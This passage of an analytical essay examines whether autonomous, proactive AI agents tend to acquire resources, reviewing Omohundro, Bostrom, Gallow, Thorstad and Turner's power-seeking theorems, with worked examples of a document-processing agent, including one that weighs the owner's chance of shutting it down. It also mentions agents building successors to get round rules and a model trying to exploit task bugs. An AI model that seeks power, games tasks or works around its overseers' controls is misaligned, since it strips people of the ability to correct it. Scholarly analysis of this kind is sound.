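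### Costs, and desires chosen at random

An agent may have no reason to pursue a resource even if it would be useful. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. A large $B$ is therefore not enough to satisfy the inequality. He accuses some of the argument's defenders of inferring that pursuing a resource would be rational from the claim that having it would be valuable.

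The benefit also depends on the agent keeping its goal, because a resource gained today helps only if the agent still has the same goal when it uses the resource. Bostrom thought agents would generally protect their goals for this sort of reason, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to.

Some defenders reply that a superintelligence would face much lower costs than humans do. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about its desires. This seems too strong. If a more capable agent can build the same solar panel with half the energy and in half the time, it has more of both left for any goal they could serve. But he is right that an agent may also dislike acquiring resources, and greater intelligence would not remove that dislike.

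Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute some writers' expectation that powerful systems would leave humanity alone because resources are plentiful elsewhere. They point out that an agent can take both those resources and the Earth's. It will leave the Earth alone only if stripping it uses more resources than it yields, which they find hard to believe when each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, an agent in their model trades with humans for as long as trading brings in more than taking would.

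Gallow then asks what happens if nobody knows anything about the agent's desires. He assigns a number to each complete way the world could turn out, representing how much the agent wants it, and treats the numbers as independent random draws. Each draw has the same average and is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. For any two actions, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. Any set of desires that favours acquiring a machine over processing documents, for example, has an equally likely mirror image that favours processing documents.

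With three or more actions, the odds are no longer equal, and Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action is certain to lead to one particular world, its value varies as much as a single random draw. If it could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its value is the average of four draws, which varies half as much. The more variable value is more often the highest or the lowest of several. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance.

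He also finds a bias towards keeping more choices open. Suppose an agent sees one prize a day for five days and must take one on the day it appears. If its desires are random, the first prize is its favourite only 20% of the time, so it waits 80% of the time. But having more choices later does not necessarily mean having more resources, or even being safer. In another of his examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. The bias towards more choices makes it more likely to play.

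The result about pairs of actions is less damaging to the argument than it may seem, because resource acquisition covers many plans. Suppose that getting a machine first makes nine plans possible, while not getting it leaves only one, and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. Any one of the nine then has an even chance of being better than the tenth, but the best plan begins with getting the machine 90% of the time.

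In replies to comments on a draft, Gallow accepted that an early action has an advantage when more plans begin with it. He added that such plans leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he did not know which effect would be larger.

Gallow's assumption that desires are independent is harder to accept. It means that an agent's desire for a world with 600 documents and a second machine is unrelated to its desire for a world with 600 documents and no second machine, so the agent might love one and hate the other. An agent whose goal concerns only documents would value them equally. Gallow challenged his critics to say which distribution of desires they would use instead. That is a fair demand if the aim is to predict what an agent will do when nobody knows anything about it, as Bostrom hoped to do, but people who build an agent for a particular job usually know more about it.

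This also explains much of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney. Tarsney's argument about all-purpose resources works only if the agent can reach the same outcome with or without the resource. If an outcome's description includes how the agent reached it, no outcome can be reached both ways, so neither set of lotteries can contain the other.

### Reasons not to acquire

An agent that cares how it reaches its goal may have a reason not to acquire resources besides the time and energy involved. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this point to argue against the fourth premise. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So even if a resource would help with one of an agent's goals, the agent won't necessarily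 pursue it at the expense of all its other goals.

The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares allows for this. Thorstad is an agent for whom $\Delta$ is large. He still hopes to receive his salary every month, so his objection is to certain methods of getting money and certain amounts of it. He argues that defenders have not shown that artificial agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point, that states may want power without wanting to destroy every competitor because states place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. This is all consistent with a more limited prediction, that agents will gain resources when they give up little to do so and don't object to the methods.

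Defenders have several answers. Tarsney agrees that if agents can have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, nobody can be certain what an unknown agent will do. But without any information about its preferences, an intrinsic attraction to power is just as likely. The two possibilities cancel out, and the usefulness of power still makes the agent more likely to seek it than not. This answer depends on ignorance, so it weakens as designers learn more about their agents' preferences.

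Omohundro doubted that designers could reliably add an aversion. He imagined a system with a kind of revulsion at changing its own code, and predicted that it would build other agents to do the modified computations instead. The example works because the revulsion covers only one kind of action and leaves the goal unchanged. A system that cared about the result, such as whether other people lost their resources, would gain nothing by having another agent take them.

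Thorstad thinks modern systems are more likely to care about such results than the early arguments assumed. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the relevant reasons, but it is much weaker evidence about how an agent would act if it could really obtain resources, because describing the right choice is easier than making it.

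The other way to block the argument is to build agents that don't maximise anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent could accept any plan that was good enough, much as the Softbot did. They doubt that this would make a powerful agent safe, because it could get a good enough result by building a second agent that does maximise, and that second agent would have strong reason to gather resources.

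## Whether autonomy and proactiveness imply resource acquisition

Autonomy and proactiveness imply resource acquisition only if no system could have both without acquiring resources. A single autonomous, proactive system that acquires none is therefore enough to show that they don't.

Omohundro and Bostrom make a claim about most agents, so one exception would not refute it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, treats every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long as a possible goal and discards those that would be impractical to compute. It calls a strategy convergent if the strategy seems to be part of the best plan anyone could find for at least 90% of the remaining goals, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. Gathering resources would still be convergent under this definition if one goal in ten gave an agent no reason to do it.

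### A thermostat and a file compressor

A thermostat acquires no resources, so it would be a counterexample to the implication if it were autonomous and proactive. It is both by Franklin and Graesser's account, since they accept that a thermostat is an agent under their definition and hold that every such agent is "goal-oriented", a property they also call "pro-active". But they explain the term as meaning that an agent does not simply act in response to its environment, and a thermostat only responds to the temperature. Wooldridge and Jennings define proactiveness in nearly the same words, so someone who believed that autonomy and proactiveness imply resource acquisition could fairly refuse to count the thermostat.

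Sumpy, a program that looks after the files on a Unix computer, is harder to dismiss. It consists of four simpler agents. One moves through the file system, one compresses files, one makes backups, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Sumpy does all this without waiting for a user's instructions, so it seems both autonomous and proactive.

Sumpy frees disk space by compressing files, but the benefit goes to the people who use the computer. It also gives up processor time by going to sleep when other programs need it most. An agent inclined to gather resources would keep that time for itself. Sumpy's backups take up storage, but only because storing copies is part of the job.

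An agent can be autonomous even if its options are as limited as Sumpy's and none of its actions would bring in resources. Franklin and Graesser reason similarly about Sumpy's parts. The compressing agent can suppress the wandering one, but they argue that the wandering agent can still be autonomous, just as prisoners and people riding in elevators are autonomous although they cannot go wherever they like.

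### Pursuing a goal and choosing the best way to reach it

Wooldridge and Jennings say proactive agents are "able to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", which is an ability an agent might use only now and then. Omohundro says an intelligent system takes the actions "most likely to accomplish that goal", which describes how the system chooses in general. The word "most" also makes a large difference, because an action can serve a goal without being the one most likely to accomplish it.

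Suppose that $V(p)$ is the number of documents the document-processing agent finishes under plan $p$. Its behaviour is goal-directed, at least in a minimal sense, if

$$V(p) > V(\text{idle}).$$

If Omohundro's condition is adapted from likelihoods to numbers of documents, the agent must instead choose a plan for which

$$V(p) \ge V(p') \quad \text{for every available plan } p'.$$

In the earlier example, the agent had 60 machine-hours and could finish 600 documents by carrying on, or 640 by first requesting more machine time. Both plans are goal-directed because both are better than doing nothing, but only the plan that includes the request meets the second condition.

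The second condition is close to expected-utility maximisation, which Tarsney calls "undeniably a substantive assumption", though the assumption concerns how the agent chooses means, not its final goals. The phrase "goal-directed behaviour" does not by itself imply this condition.

Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, so he did not think that having a goal was enough by itself either. He expected learning and self-improvement to make these systems behave as he described. He could therefore reply that Sumpy is too weak for his claim to apply, and that a more powerful system would rewrite itself until it chose better.

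Under the 1995 definition, an autonomous agent has some kind of control over its internal state, but this does not imply self-improvement. A calendar program has that kind of control when it updates its own list of meetings, even though it may have no way to change how it schedules them.

### Five missing premises

An argument from autonomy and proactiveness to resource acquisition needs at least five additions:

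- The agent has a model of the world that includes resources and what they would do for it.
- It has actions that obtain them.
- It has a goal that more resources would serve, even after the cost of getting them.
- It has a strong enough tendency to choose the best means.
- It has no rule against taking them.

Removing these additions from the document-processing agent one at a time shows that each makes a difference. The agent in every row of the table is autonomous and proactive, since it works unsupervised, decides which document to process next, and chases missing pages without prompting. It has all of the additions except the one named in that row.

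| What the agent lacks | Why it does not request more machine time |
|---|---|
| A model that includes resources | It can email its owner, but it does not know that a request would bring in more hours |
| An action that obtains them | It knows that more hours would help, but it has no way to ask |
| A goal that they would serve | Its owner wants 300 documents, and it already has time for 600 |
| A tendency to choose the best means | It adopts the first workable plan it finds, which is to carry on |
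| Freedom from rules against taking | Its owner has told it never to ask for more hours, and it obeys |

An agent may need to know a lot before it seeks resources. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* suggests that many instrumental strategies should arise once an agent understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that programmers surround it, and that the wider world can affect its goals. A program can schedule meetings on its own initiative without understanding any of this.

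An agent can also acquire resources without understanding why they are useful. Arbital's entry on instrumental convergence describes a system that does better after its programmers give it more computing power. If training then reinforces behaviour related to that improvement, the system may come to seek computing power without working out why it helps. The Brussels robots also sought energy without reasoning about what it was for. The five additions therefore support acquisition by reasoning, but an agent without all of them could still acquire resources for other reasons.

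An agent may not have a goal that gives it a reason to acquire resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. If that agent had a detailed model of the world and always chose the best means to its goal, it would be especially good at avoiding resource use.

The alternatives determine how strongly an agent must tend to choose the best means before it will acquire resources. An agent that accepts any plan for at least 500 documents might carry on or make the request, since both plans are good enough. An agent that insists on at least 620 has to make the request, even though it isn't trying to maximise anything. So an agent that settles for "good enough" may still acquire resources if its standard is high.

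An agent that chooses well may also have reason not to acquire a resource. As Arbital points out, a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket would be a better choice. Similarly, an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would not tear apart a working paperclip factory for its materials, at least until the factory had done its job.

Rules against taking resources are the most disputed of the five. Responsible Intelligent Systems describes Omohundro's argument as being about systems whose goals always justify the means. This fairly describes an agent with a single goal and no other constraints, but Wooldridge and Jennings do not require an agent to be like that. An agent can process documents on its own initiative and still refuse to break into somebody else's computer to process more.

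Omohundro doubted that constraints would hold. He expected a powerful system to treat operating-system barriers against changing its own code as problems to solve. Such a barrier is outside the agent's goals, so an agent that wants what lies behind it has a reason to look for a way through. A rule can instead affect what the agent wants to do, but, like the revulsion Omohundro imagined, it may cover too little. In Arbital's example, programmers make an AI value having an off-switch, and it builds other agents without one. This is a good reason to doubt that a particular rule will work, but it does not show that an autonomous and proactive agent cannot have an effective one.

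### Getting what a plan needs

Plan-specific acquisition follows more easily. Let $R(p)$ again be the set of things that plan $p$ needs and $R_i$ the set of things that agent $i$ already has. What the plan still lacks is

$$M(p) = R(p) \setminus R_i,$$

that is, everything in $R(p)$ that is not in $R_i$. If an agent uses means-end reasoning and has adopted $p$, it makes each item in $M(p)$ a new goal. It must know about the missing items, have some way to get them and be free to do so. But it does not have to look for the best possible plan, and its goal can be satiable.

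Even this does not follow strictly from proactiveness, because an agent can take the initiative without planning. Franklin and Graesser classify Sumpy by its layers of simple behaviours and contrast it with the Softbot, which they call a planning agent. But an agent that does plan will acquire whatever its plan requires that it doesn't already have, if it can.

An agent can acquire resources without any special desire for them. In Arbital's example, airline passengers need no separate drive to buy tickets, because they buy them only to get somewhere.

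For the same reason, means-end reasoning does not by itself lead to general accumulation. When the agent gets the last missing item, $M(p)$ is empty and the plan generates no more acquisition goals. The document-processing agent can finish its next document with one machine, so a second machine is not in $R(p)$. The agent would have a reason to get a second one only if it compared that plan with others, including plans that begin by acquiring things it could do without.

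Arbital gives a quick argument for a more general conclusion. In it, a highly capable player at the start of a very complicated game has to choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. We can be fairly confident that the player will keep the option of gathering more, even if we know little else about the player's strategy. This seems right, but never gathering resources again is a drastic commitment, which even someone who expected to need only one postage stamp next year would refuse. The argument applies equally to an agent that fetches one missing item and to one that builds up a large stock, so it doesn't show which kind of agent the player is.

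*Power seeking* better links autonomy and proactiveness to resource acquisition. It describes two people on their way to an airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if their bus breaks down. The money gives that person more power because it lets her change her plan when something unexpected happens. The paper argues that sufficiently capable agents will need, and will converge on, plans that still work in an uncooperative world.

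An agent that doesn't know what it will need might prefer general resources to particular ones. Suppose that five different things could go wrong on the traveller's journey, that at most one of them will, and that each has a different remedy costing £40. Buying all five remedies in advance would cost her £200, but carrying £40 in cash would let her buy whichever one she needed.

Her reserve is still limited, because another £40 would not protect her any further against these five problems. She also has to think about possible failures before they happen. Wooldridge and Jennings require an agent to respond to changes in good time, but an agent could do that by waiting until the bus breaks down and then looking for another.

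### Running without anyone's help

The best argument that an agent must acquire resources starts from autonomy. Every running machine uses energy, and a program on a rented server also costs money to run. If a person has to recharge the battery or top up the account, it may seem that the agent is not operating "without the direct intervention of humans or others", as Wooldridge and Jennings require. An autonomous agent would then have to replenish its own supplies, which is a form of resource acquisition.

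The earlier equation for a changing budget can test this argument if we add a term for what other people supply:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - c + g + s.$$

Here $c$ is what the agent uses each hour, $g$ is what it obtains for itself, and $s$ is what others provide. If a robot starts with 60 units of energy, uses 10 an hour and gets nothing back, it stops after six hours. In the long run, it can keep going only if

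$$g + s \ge c.$$

This does not require $g$ to be positive. A robot that gets 10 units an hour from a power cable can run for years without obtaining any energy for itself, and so can a program whose owner pays the server bill. The argument shows that an agent must replenish its own supplies only when nobody else does.

A defender of the argument could reply that an agent that depends on a power cable is not autonomous. Castelfranchi (1995), whom Wooldridge and Jennings cite for their account of autonomy, offers some support for this reply. He argues in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that social dependence and power relations limit an agent's autonomy, and an owner who can cut off a robot's electricity has power over it.

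But Castelfranchi also treats autonomy as a relation. In slides from a later talk, Castelfranchi (2011) explains that an agent can be autonomous from one party but not another, and for one goal but not another. The document-processing agent may be autonomous from its user in choosing its next document but depend on an electricity company for power. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) adds that working within a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also give the agent powers and resources, and may even increase its autonomy. On this view, an agent with a supplier could have more autonomy than it would alone.

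Wooldridge and Jennings also probably did not mean that an autonomous agent must provide its own resources. They compared an agent to a Unix process, which depends on the operating system for processor time and memory. If that dependence ruled out autonomy, a Unix process would not meet their definition.

The inequality describes what must happen for a robot to keep running, but a robot might not do what is necessary. If it works for six hours, ignores the charging station and stops with an empty battery, it was still autonomous and proactive until then. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to act over some period of time, but they set no minimum. Any robot still running after a year must have got energy from somewhere, but this doesn't show that it sought the energy, since a person may have supplied it.

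The argument is sound for an agent that has no supplier and does whatever it must to keep running. But it gives even this agent a reason only to replace what it uses, not to collect more. An agent that uses 10 units an hour needs to collect an average of 10 units an hour and have enough storage to last between charges.

### Agents that generate their own goals

Castelfranchi distinguishes executive from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy decides how to reach a goal, even if somebody else chose the goal. An agent with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. His later slides describe this as the complete form of autonomy. The document-processing agent exercises executive autonomy when it decides which document to process first. It would need motivational autonomy to adopt a goal of its own, such as translating poetry.

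In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995), Luck and d'Inverno treated the ability to generate goals as essential to autonomy. In their framework, an object has attributes and actions, and an agent is an object with at least one goal, which may belong to someone else. A coffee cup is an agent while it serves someone's purpose by holding their coffee, but only an object when it stands unused on a table.

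An autonomous agent must also have at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals. Greed, for example, does not specify any particular state of the world, but it could lead an agent to form the goal of robbing a bank if the agent's other motivations allowed it.

Luck and d'Inverno thought that ordinary programs lacked motivations of this kind, so they would probably not count Sumpy as autonomous. Their example of an autonomous agent, a factory robot, also seems to favour the implication. The robot has three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (maintaining its power level) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its power runs low, it may stop fitting tyres and adopt the goal of recharging its batteries. If it is about to overheat, it can adopt the goal of pausing.

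The robot seeks energy, but it does so because Luck and d'Inverno included hunger among its motivations. Their definition requires only that

$$\text{motivations} \neq \varnothing,$$

or in words, that the agent has at least one motivation of any kind. If we remove hunger and self-preservation and connect the robot to a power cable, it still has achievement. It can still generate goals such as fitting a tyre to the next car, so it is still autonomous by their definition, but it has no reason to look for energy.

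If the robot ran on batteries instead, it might decide to recharge even if it had no hunger, because it could not fit tyres without power. Recharging would then be an instrumental goal, as eating was for Toda's Fungus Eater. But means-end reasoning would explain why this robot seeks energy, and the ability to generate goals from motivations would add nothing to the explanation. Luck and d'Inverno left open exactly how motivations produce goals, so their framework does not specify which goals a given motivation would produce.

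An agent doesn't need goals of its own to acquire resources. Omohundro's chess robot gets its goal from its designer, and the danger he describes comes from the wide range of means it will consider. Whether an agent acquires resources therefore depends more on its executive autonomy than on its motivational autonomy. A robot that chose its own goals but could only rearrange the books on one shelf would be much less likely to gather resources than a chess robot with a bank account.

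Motivational autonomy could make trade more likely. One guarantee Castelfranchi describes is "self-interested goal adoption", in which an agent adopts another's goal only when this serves a goal of its own. Such an agent might ask for machine time in return for processing another agent's documents. But it might also help because it wanted the same documents finished, in which case it would need nothing in return.

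Whether an agent generates its own goals makes the most difference to which resources are useful to it. An agent with a single assigned goal can often work out what it needs and get it. An agent that expects new goals, but doesn't know what they will be, is better off with resources it can use for many purposes, such as money or computing power. But it has a reason to gather them only if its present goals give some weight to its later ones. Otherwise, preparing for later goals takes time away from the present ones.

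## What a longer time horizon changes

An agent that gathers resources gives up time now for a later benefit, so its reason to gather them depends on how far ahead it looks. AI systems can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, and researchers often call this a longer "time horizon". This alone does not show that newer systems have more reason to gather resources, because people use "horizon" for three different quantities and only one of them enters the argument directly.

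### Three meanings of "horizon"

A longer time horizon can mean that a system runs for longer. A spam filter can run for ten years, but it judges each message separately, without taking into account what might happen next year.

Another is the length of task that a system can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this measure famous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human times.

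The figures have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR then added much longer tasks and published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

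These figures mostly describe tasks that a computer can mark. The update also included work that needs judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Using data on real work inside two AI companies, Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusted the company's figure upwards) and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Cheating can also distort the measurement. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit bugs or break the rules of a task.

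METR points out that even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show how long a model can run by itself, because models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR also treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task. Similarly, if a person would need six minutes for each document, the document-processing agent of the earlier sections has a six-minute task, even if it has a million documents to process.

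The third meaning is the planning horizon, or how far ahead outcomes count in the agent's choices. A program that recommends pension contributions might run for one second but consider the next forty years. A coding agent might complete work that would take a person a week but give no weight to anything that happens after it hands in the code.

Of the three, only the planning horizon determines how much a later benefit counts, though the others matter indirectly. An agent that will run for only 30 hours can't use a new machine for longer than that, although it may care about what others do with the machine afterwards. An agent that can complete only short tasks may be unable to carry out a complicated purchase.

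### When a second machine is worth buying

The document-processing agent handles 10 documents an hour on one machine and can stop work for 20 hours to buy a second. Suppose that it wants to process as many documents as possible, that it has $T$ hours left, and that nothing after those hours counts. If it carries on, it finishes $10T$ documents. If it buys the machine first, it finishes $20(T-20)$. Buying is better if

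$$20(T - 20) > 10T, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad T > 40.$$

| Hours left | Documents without buying | Documents after buying one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 200 |
| 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

The agent's goal, abilities and offer are the same in every row. With 30 hours left it would lose 100 documents by buying, and with 100 hours left it would gain 600. If someone handed it the machine at the start, it would gain $10T$ documents, which grows with the horizon. Fetching the machine loses 20 hours of work by two machines, or 400 documents, at any horizon.

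If the agent is going to buy a second machine at all, it should do so at once. Each hour it spends processing documents before the purchase is an hour with one machine instead of two, so it processes 10 fewer documents overall. Someone watching the agent for its first 20 hours would see it gather resources and do none of its job.

More generally, suppose that a resource takes $C$ hours to get and multiplies the agent's speed by $k$. It is worth getting if

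$$T > \frac{kC}{k-1}.$$

For a second machine, $k$ is 2, so the threshold is twice the purchase time. An upgrade that also took 20 hours to get but made the agent only 10% faster would be worth getting only if the horizon were longer than 220 hours. A longer horizon therefore makes smaller improvements worth getting.

### Why the agent stops buying

An agent that benefits from a second machine might seem bound to benefit from a third, a fourth and so on. With 100 hours and 20 hours for each purchase, the totals are:

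| Machines | Hours left for documents | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 60 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,000 |

The agent does best with three machines. If it has $m$ machines and $t$ hours left, another is worth buying only if

$$10(m+1)(t-20) > 10mt, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad t > 20(m+1).$$

Each purchase raises the threshold by 20 hours and uses up 20 of the hours left. The agent needs 40 hours to justify its second machine and has 100 left. It needs 60 for the third and has 80 left. It can't justify a fourth, which needs 80 hours when only 60 are left.

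With 1,000 hours, the agent would accumulate 25 machines and process 130,000 documents, 13 times as many as with one machine. It would spend the first 480 hours buying machines. This is general accumulation on a fairly large scale, but it ends, and the agent would spend the remaining 520 hours processing documents.

An agent with no deadline can still stop buying machines. Suppose that it never runs out of time but always looks exactly 100 hours ahead. Its $t$ then stays at 100 instead of falling with each purchase, and it stops at four machines because a fifth would not change the number of documents it expects to finish in the next 100 hours.

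Accumulation continues much longer if what the agent already has helps it to get more. Suppose that all its machines can work on the next purchase, so that a purchase takes $20/m$ hours. The condition for buying another machine becomes

$$t > 20 + \frac{20}{m}.$$

The threshold now falls as the agent buys more. With 100 hours, the agent buys machines until it has 31, then processes about 6,230 documents. With 200 hours, it buys about 4,500 machines. Doubling the horizon now multiplies the number of machines by almost 150, instead of roughly doubling it as before. Bostrom's self-copying spacecraft is an extreme case of the same arithmetic.

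The example still assumes that sellers have thousands of machines, that nobody objects, and that documents and disk space never run out. The agent also stops buying when it has about 20 hours left, since a new machine would not have time to make up for the work it interrupted.

### Goals that the agent can finish

If the owner wants exactly 300 documents as soon as possible, the agent needs 30 hours with one machine. If it buys a second, it needs 20 hours for the purchase and 15 for the documents, 35 in total. It should therefore keep working with one machine, whether it looks ahead a week or a million years. For a satiable goal like this one, whether buying helps depends on the size of the job rather than the planning horizon. Buying makes the agent faster only if the owner wants more than 400 documents. With 600, the agent would finish in 50 hours instead of 60.

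If the owner only wants 300 documents within 100 hours and doesn't care about speed, the agent has no reason to buy a machine that is certain to be unnecessary. But suppose each machine, including the first, has a 10% chance of breaking down for good as soon as the work starts. The agent then succeeds 90% of the time with one machine, 99% with two, and 99.99% with four. If it had to buy its spares before starting and cared only about its chance of success, it would therefore buy three. That would give it four machines, one more than the agent that wanted as many documents as possible.

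This resembles Bostrom's agent that keeps counting its paperclips, but the result depends on when the agent can buy. If it can wait to see whether its machine works, it can replace a broken one in 20 hours and try again. It has time for four attempts, so its chance of success is still 99.99%, and nine times out of ten it buys nothing. An agent with a modest goal has reason to stock up on resources if it expects that it won't be able to get them later. Otherwise it can wait until it knows what its plan needs.

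### The risk of being stopped

The owner might object to the agent buying machines. Let $q$ be the chance that she shuts it down for trying and discards its work, so that nothing counts. With 100 hours left, one purchase is better than none only if

$$1600(1-q) > 1000, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q < 0.375.$$

The severity of her response matters as much as its probability. If she only cancelled the order, the agent would lose 20 hours but could still process 800 documents. Placing the order would then be worthwhile if the chance of cancellation was below 75%.

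Buying a third machine at the same risk of shutdown adds fewer documents than buying the second and endangers more work. It raises the total from 1,600 documents to 1,800, so it is worthwhile only if $q$ is below about 11%. If the owner shut the agent down a fifth of the time, the agent would still buy a second machine but not a third.

It might seem that a long enough horizon would justify any risk. For a single purchase, however, the highest acceptable risk is

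$$q = \frac{T-40}{2(T-20)},$$

which gets closer to 50% as $T$ grows but never reaches it. At 1,000 hours it is 49%. A second machine can at most double the agent's output, and a longer horizon also means that the agent loses more if the owner shuts it down.

The risk an agent should accept for another machine falls as its stock grows. Going from $m$ machines to $m+1$ multiplies its output by at most $(m+1)/m$, so it should accept only a risk of shutdown below $1/(m+1)$. If it bought machines one at a time and every purchase carried a 5% risk, it would never gain by having more than 19, no matter how far ahead it looked. But if a single order for a hundred machines also carried a 5% risk, the agent would do better to place that order. An owner who wants to discourage accumulation should therefore make the risk increase with the size of the order, or the agent will have reason to place one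 very large order. Tarsney makes a similar point, that near-absolute power would attract agents with most goals.

### Later outcomes that count for less

A deadline is one way to represent a planning horizon. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually gives later rewards less weight instead. Researchers choose a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if it is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones.

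Suppose that the document-processing agent can run forever and discounts by the hour. By buying a second machine it doubles its output but delays everything by 20 hours, so it should buy if

$$2\gamma^{20} > 1.$$

The agent should buy another machine if it gives an outcome 20 hours away more than half the weight of an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that weight is 36%, so the agent stays with one machine. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 82%, so the agent keeps buying machines until it has five.

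### What most reward functions favour

All these calculations concern one agent with a known goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a result that covers nearly all goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; published by a major machine-learning conference in 2021).

Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines, perhaps with some randomness, where it goes next. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the highest discounted total reward. They kept the states and actions fixed, varied the reward function, and asked which actions were optimal most often.

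They defined an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to get what it might want from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, E\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from $s$, and $E$ is the average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay forever, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3.

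The proofs rely on symmetry. In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a choice between rooms B and C. The agent stays forever in the room it enters. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. The left door is best in the two where A has the 3, and the right door is best in the other four.

Turner and colleagues say that the right side "contains a copy" of the left, because B could stand in for A. In any assignment where the left door is best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right door best. Each assignment that favours the left therefore has its own counterpart that favours the right, so the right door is best at least as often as the left. The same argument works for any set of rewards and for much larger environments, as long as one side contains a copy of the other.

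This guarantees only that at least half of the assignments favour the side with more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the fraction to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in one of the original toy environments. It also suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately in Pac-Man, where the player can reach a huge number of other states by staying alive.

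Discounting matters because extra options often take time to reach. Suppose the right door leads to a corridor that takes 20 steps to walk through and gives no reward, and the three rewards are assigned to the rooms as before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right door is still best in four of the six cases. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent goes right only in the two cases where A has the reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it never goes right, because 20 steps of discounting make even a reward of 3 worth too little.

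One of the theorems holds for every discount factor, but its symmetry condition is hard to satisfy because the copy has to match step by step. Another requires only the final destinations to match. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so the length of a corridor makes no difference to them.

Counting the possible endings in the document example shows that more resources bring more options only if there is time to use them. Suppose the reward depends only on how many documents the agent has finished and how many machines it owns at the deadline. With 100 hours left, the agent can finish anywhere from 0 to 1,000 documents if it doesn't buy a machine, and from 0 to 1,600 if it buys one. If each ending gets a random reward, the best one requires buying a machine about 62% of the time. With 30 hours left, the agent can reach only 201 endings by buying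 and 301 by not buying, and the figure falls to 40%.

But random rewards have the same drawback as Gallow's random desires, since an agent might like 600 documents and hate 601. With 100 hours left, an agent that simply wants more documents always buys the machine, rather than buying it 62% of the time.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents with $\gamma$ close to 1 accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their proofs cover optimal behaviour in environments that the agent can fully observe. They also gave an example where seeking power is a detour that most reward functions do not favour.

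### Agents whose goals come from training

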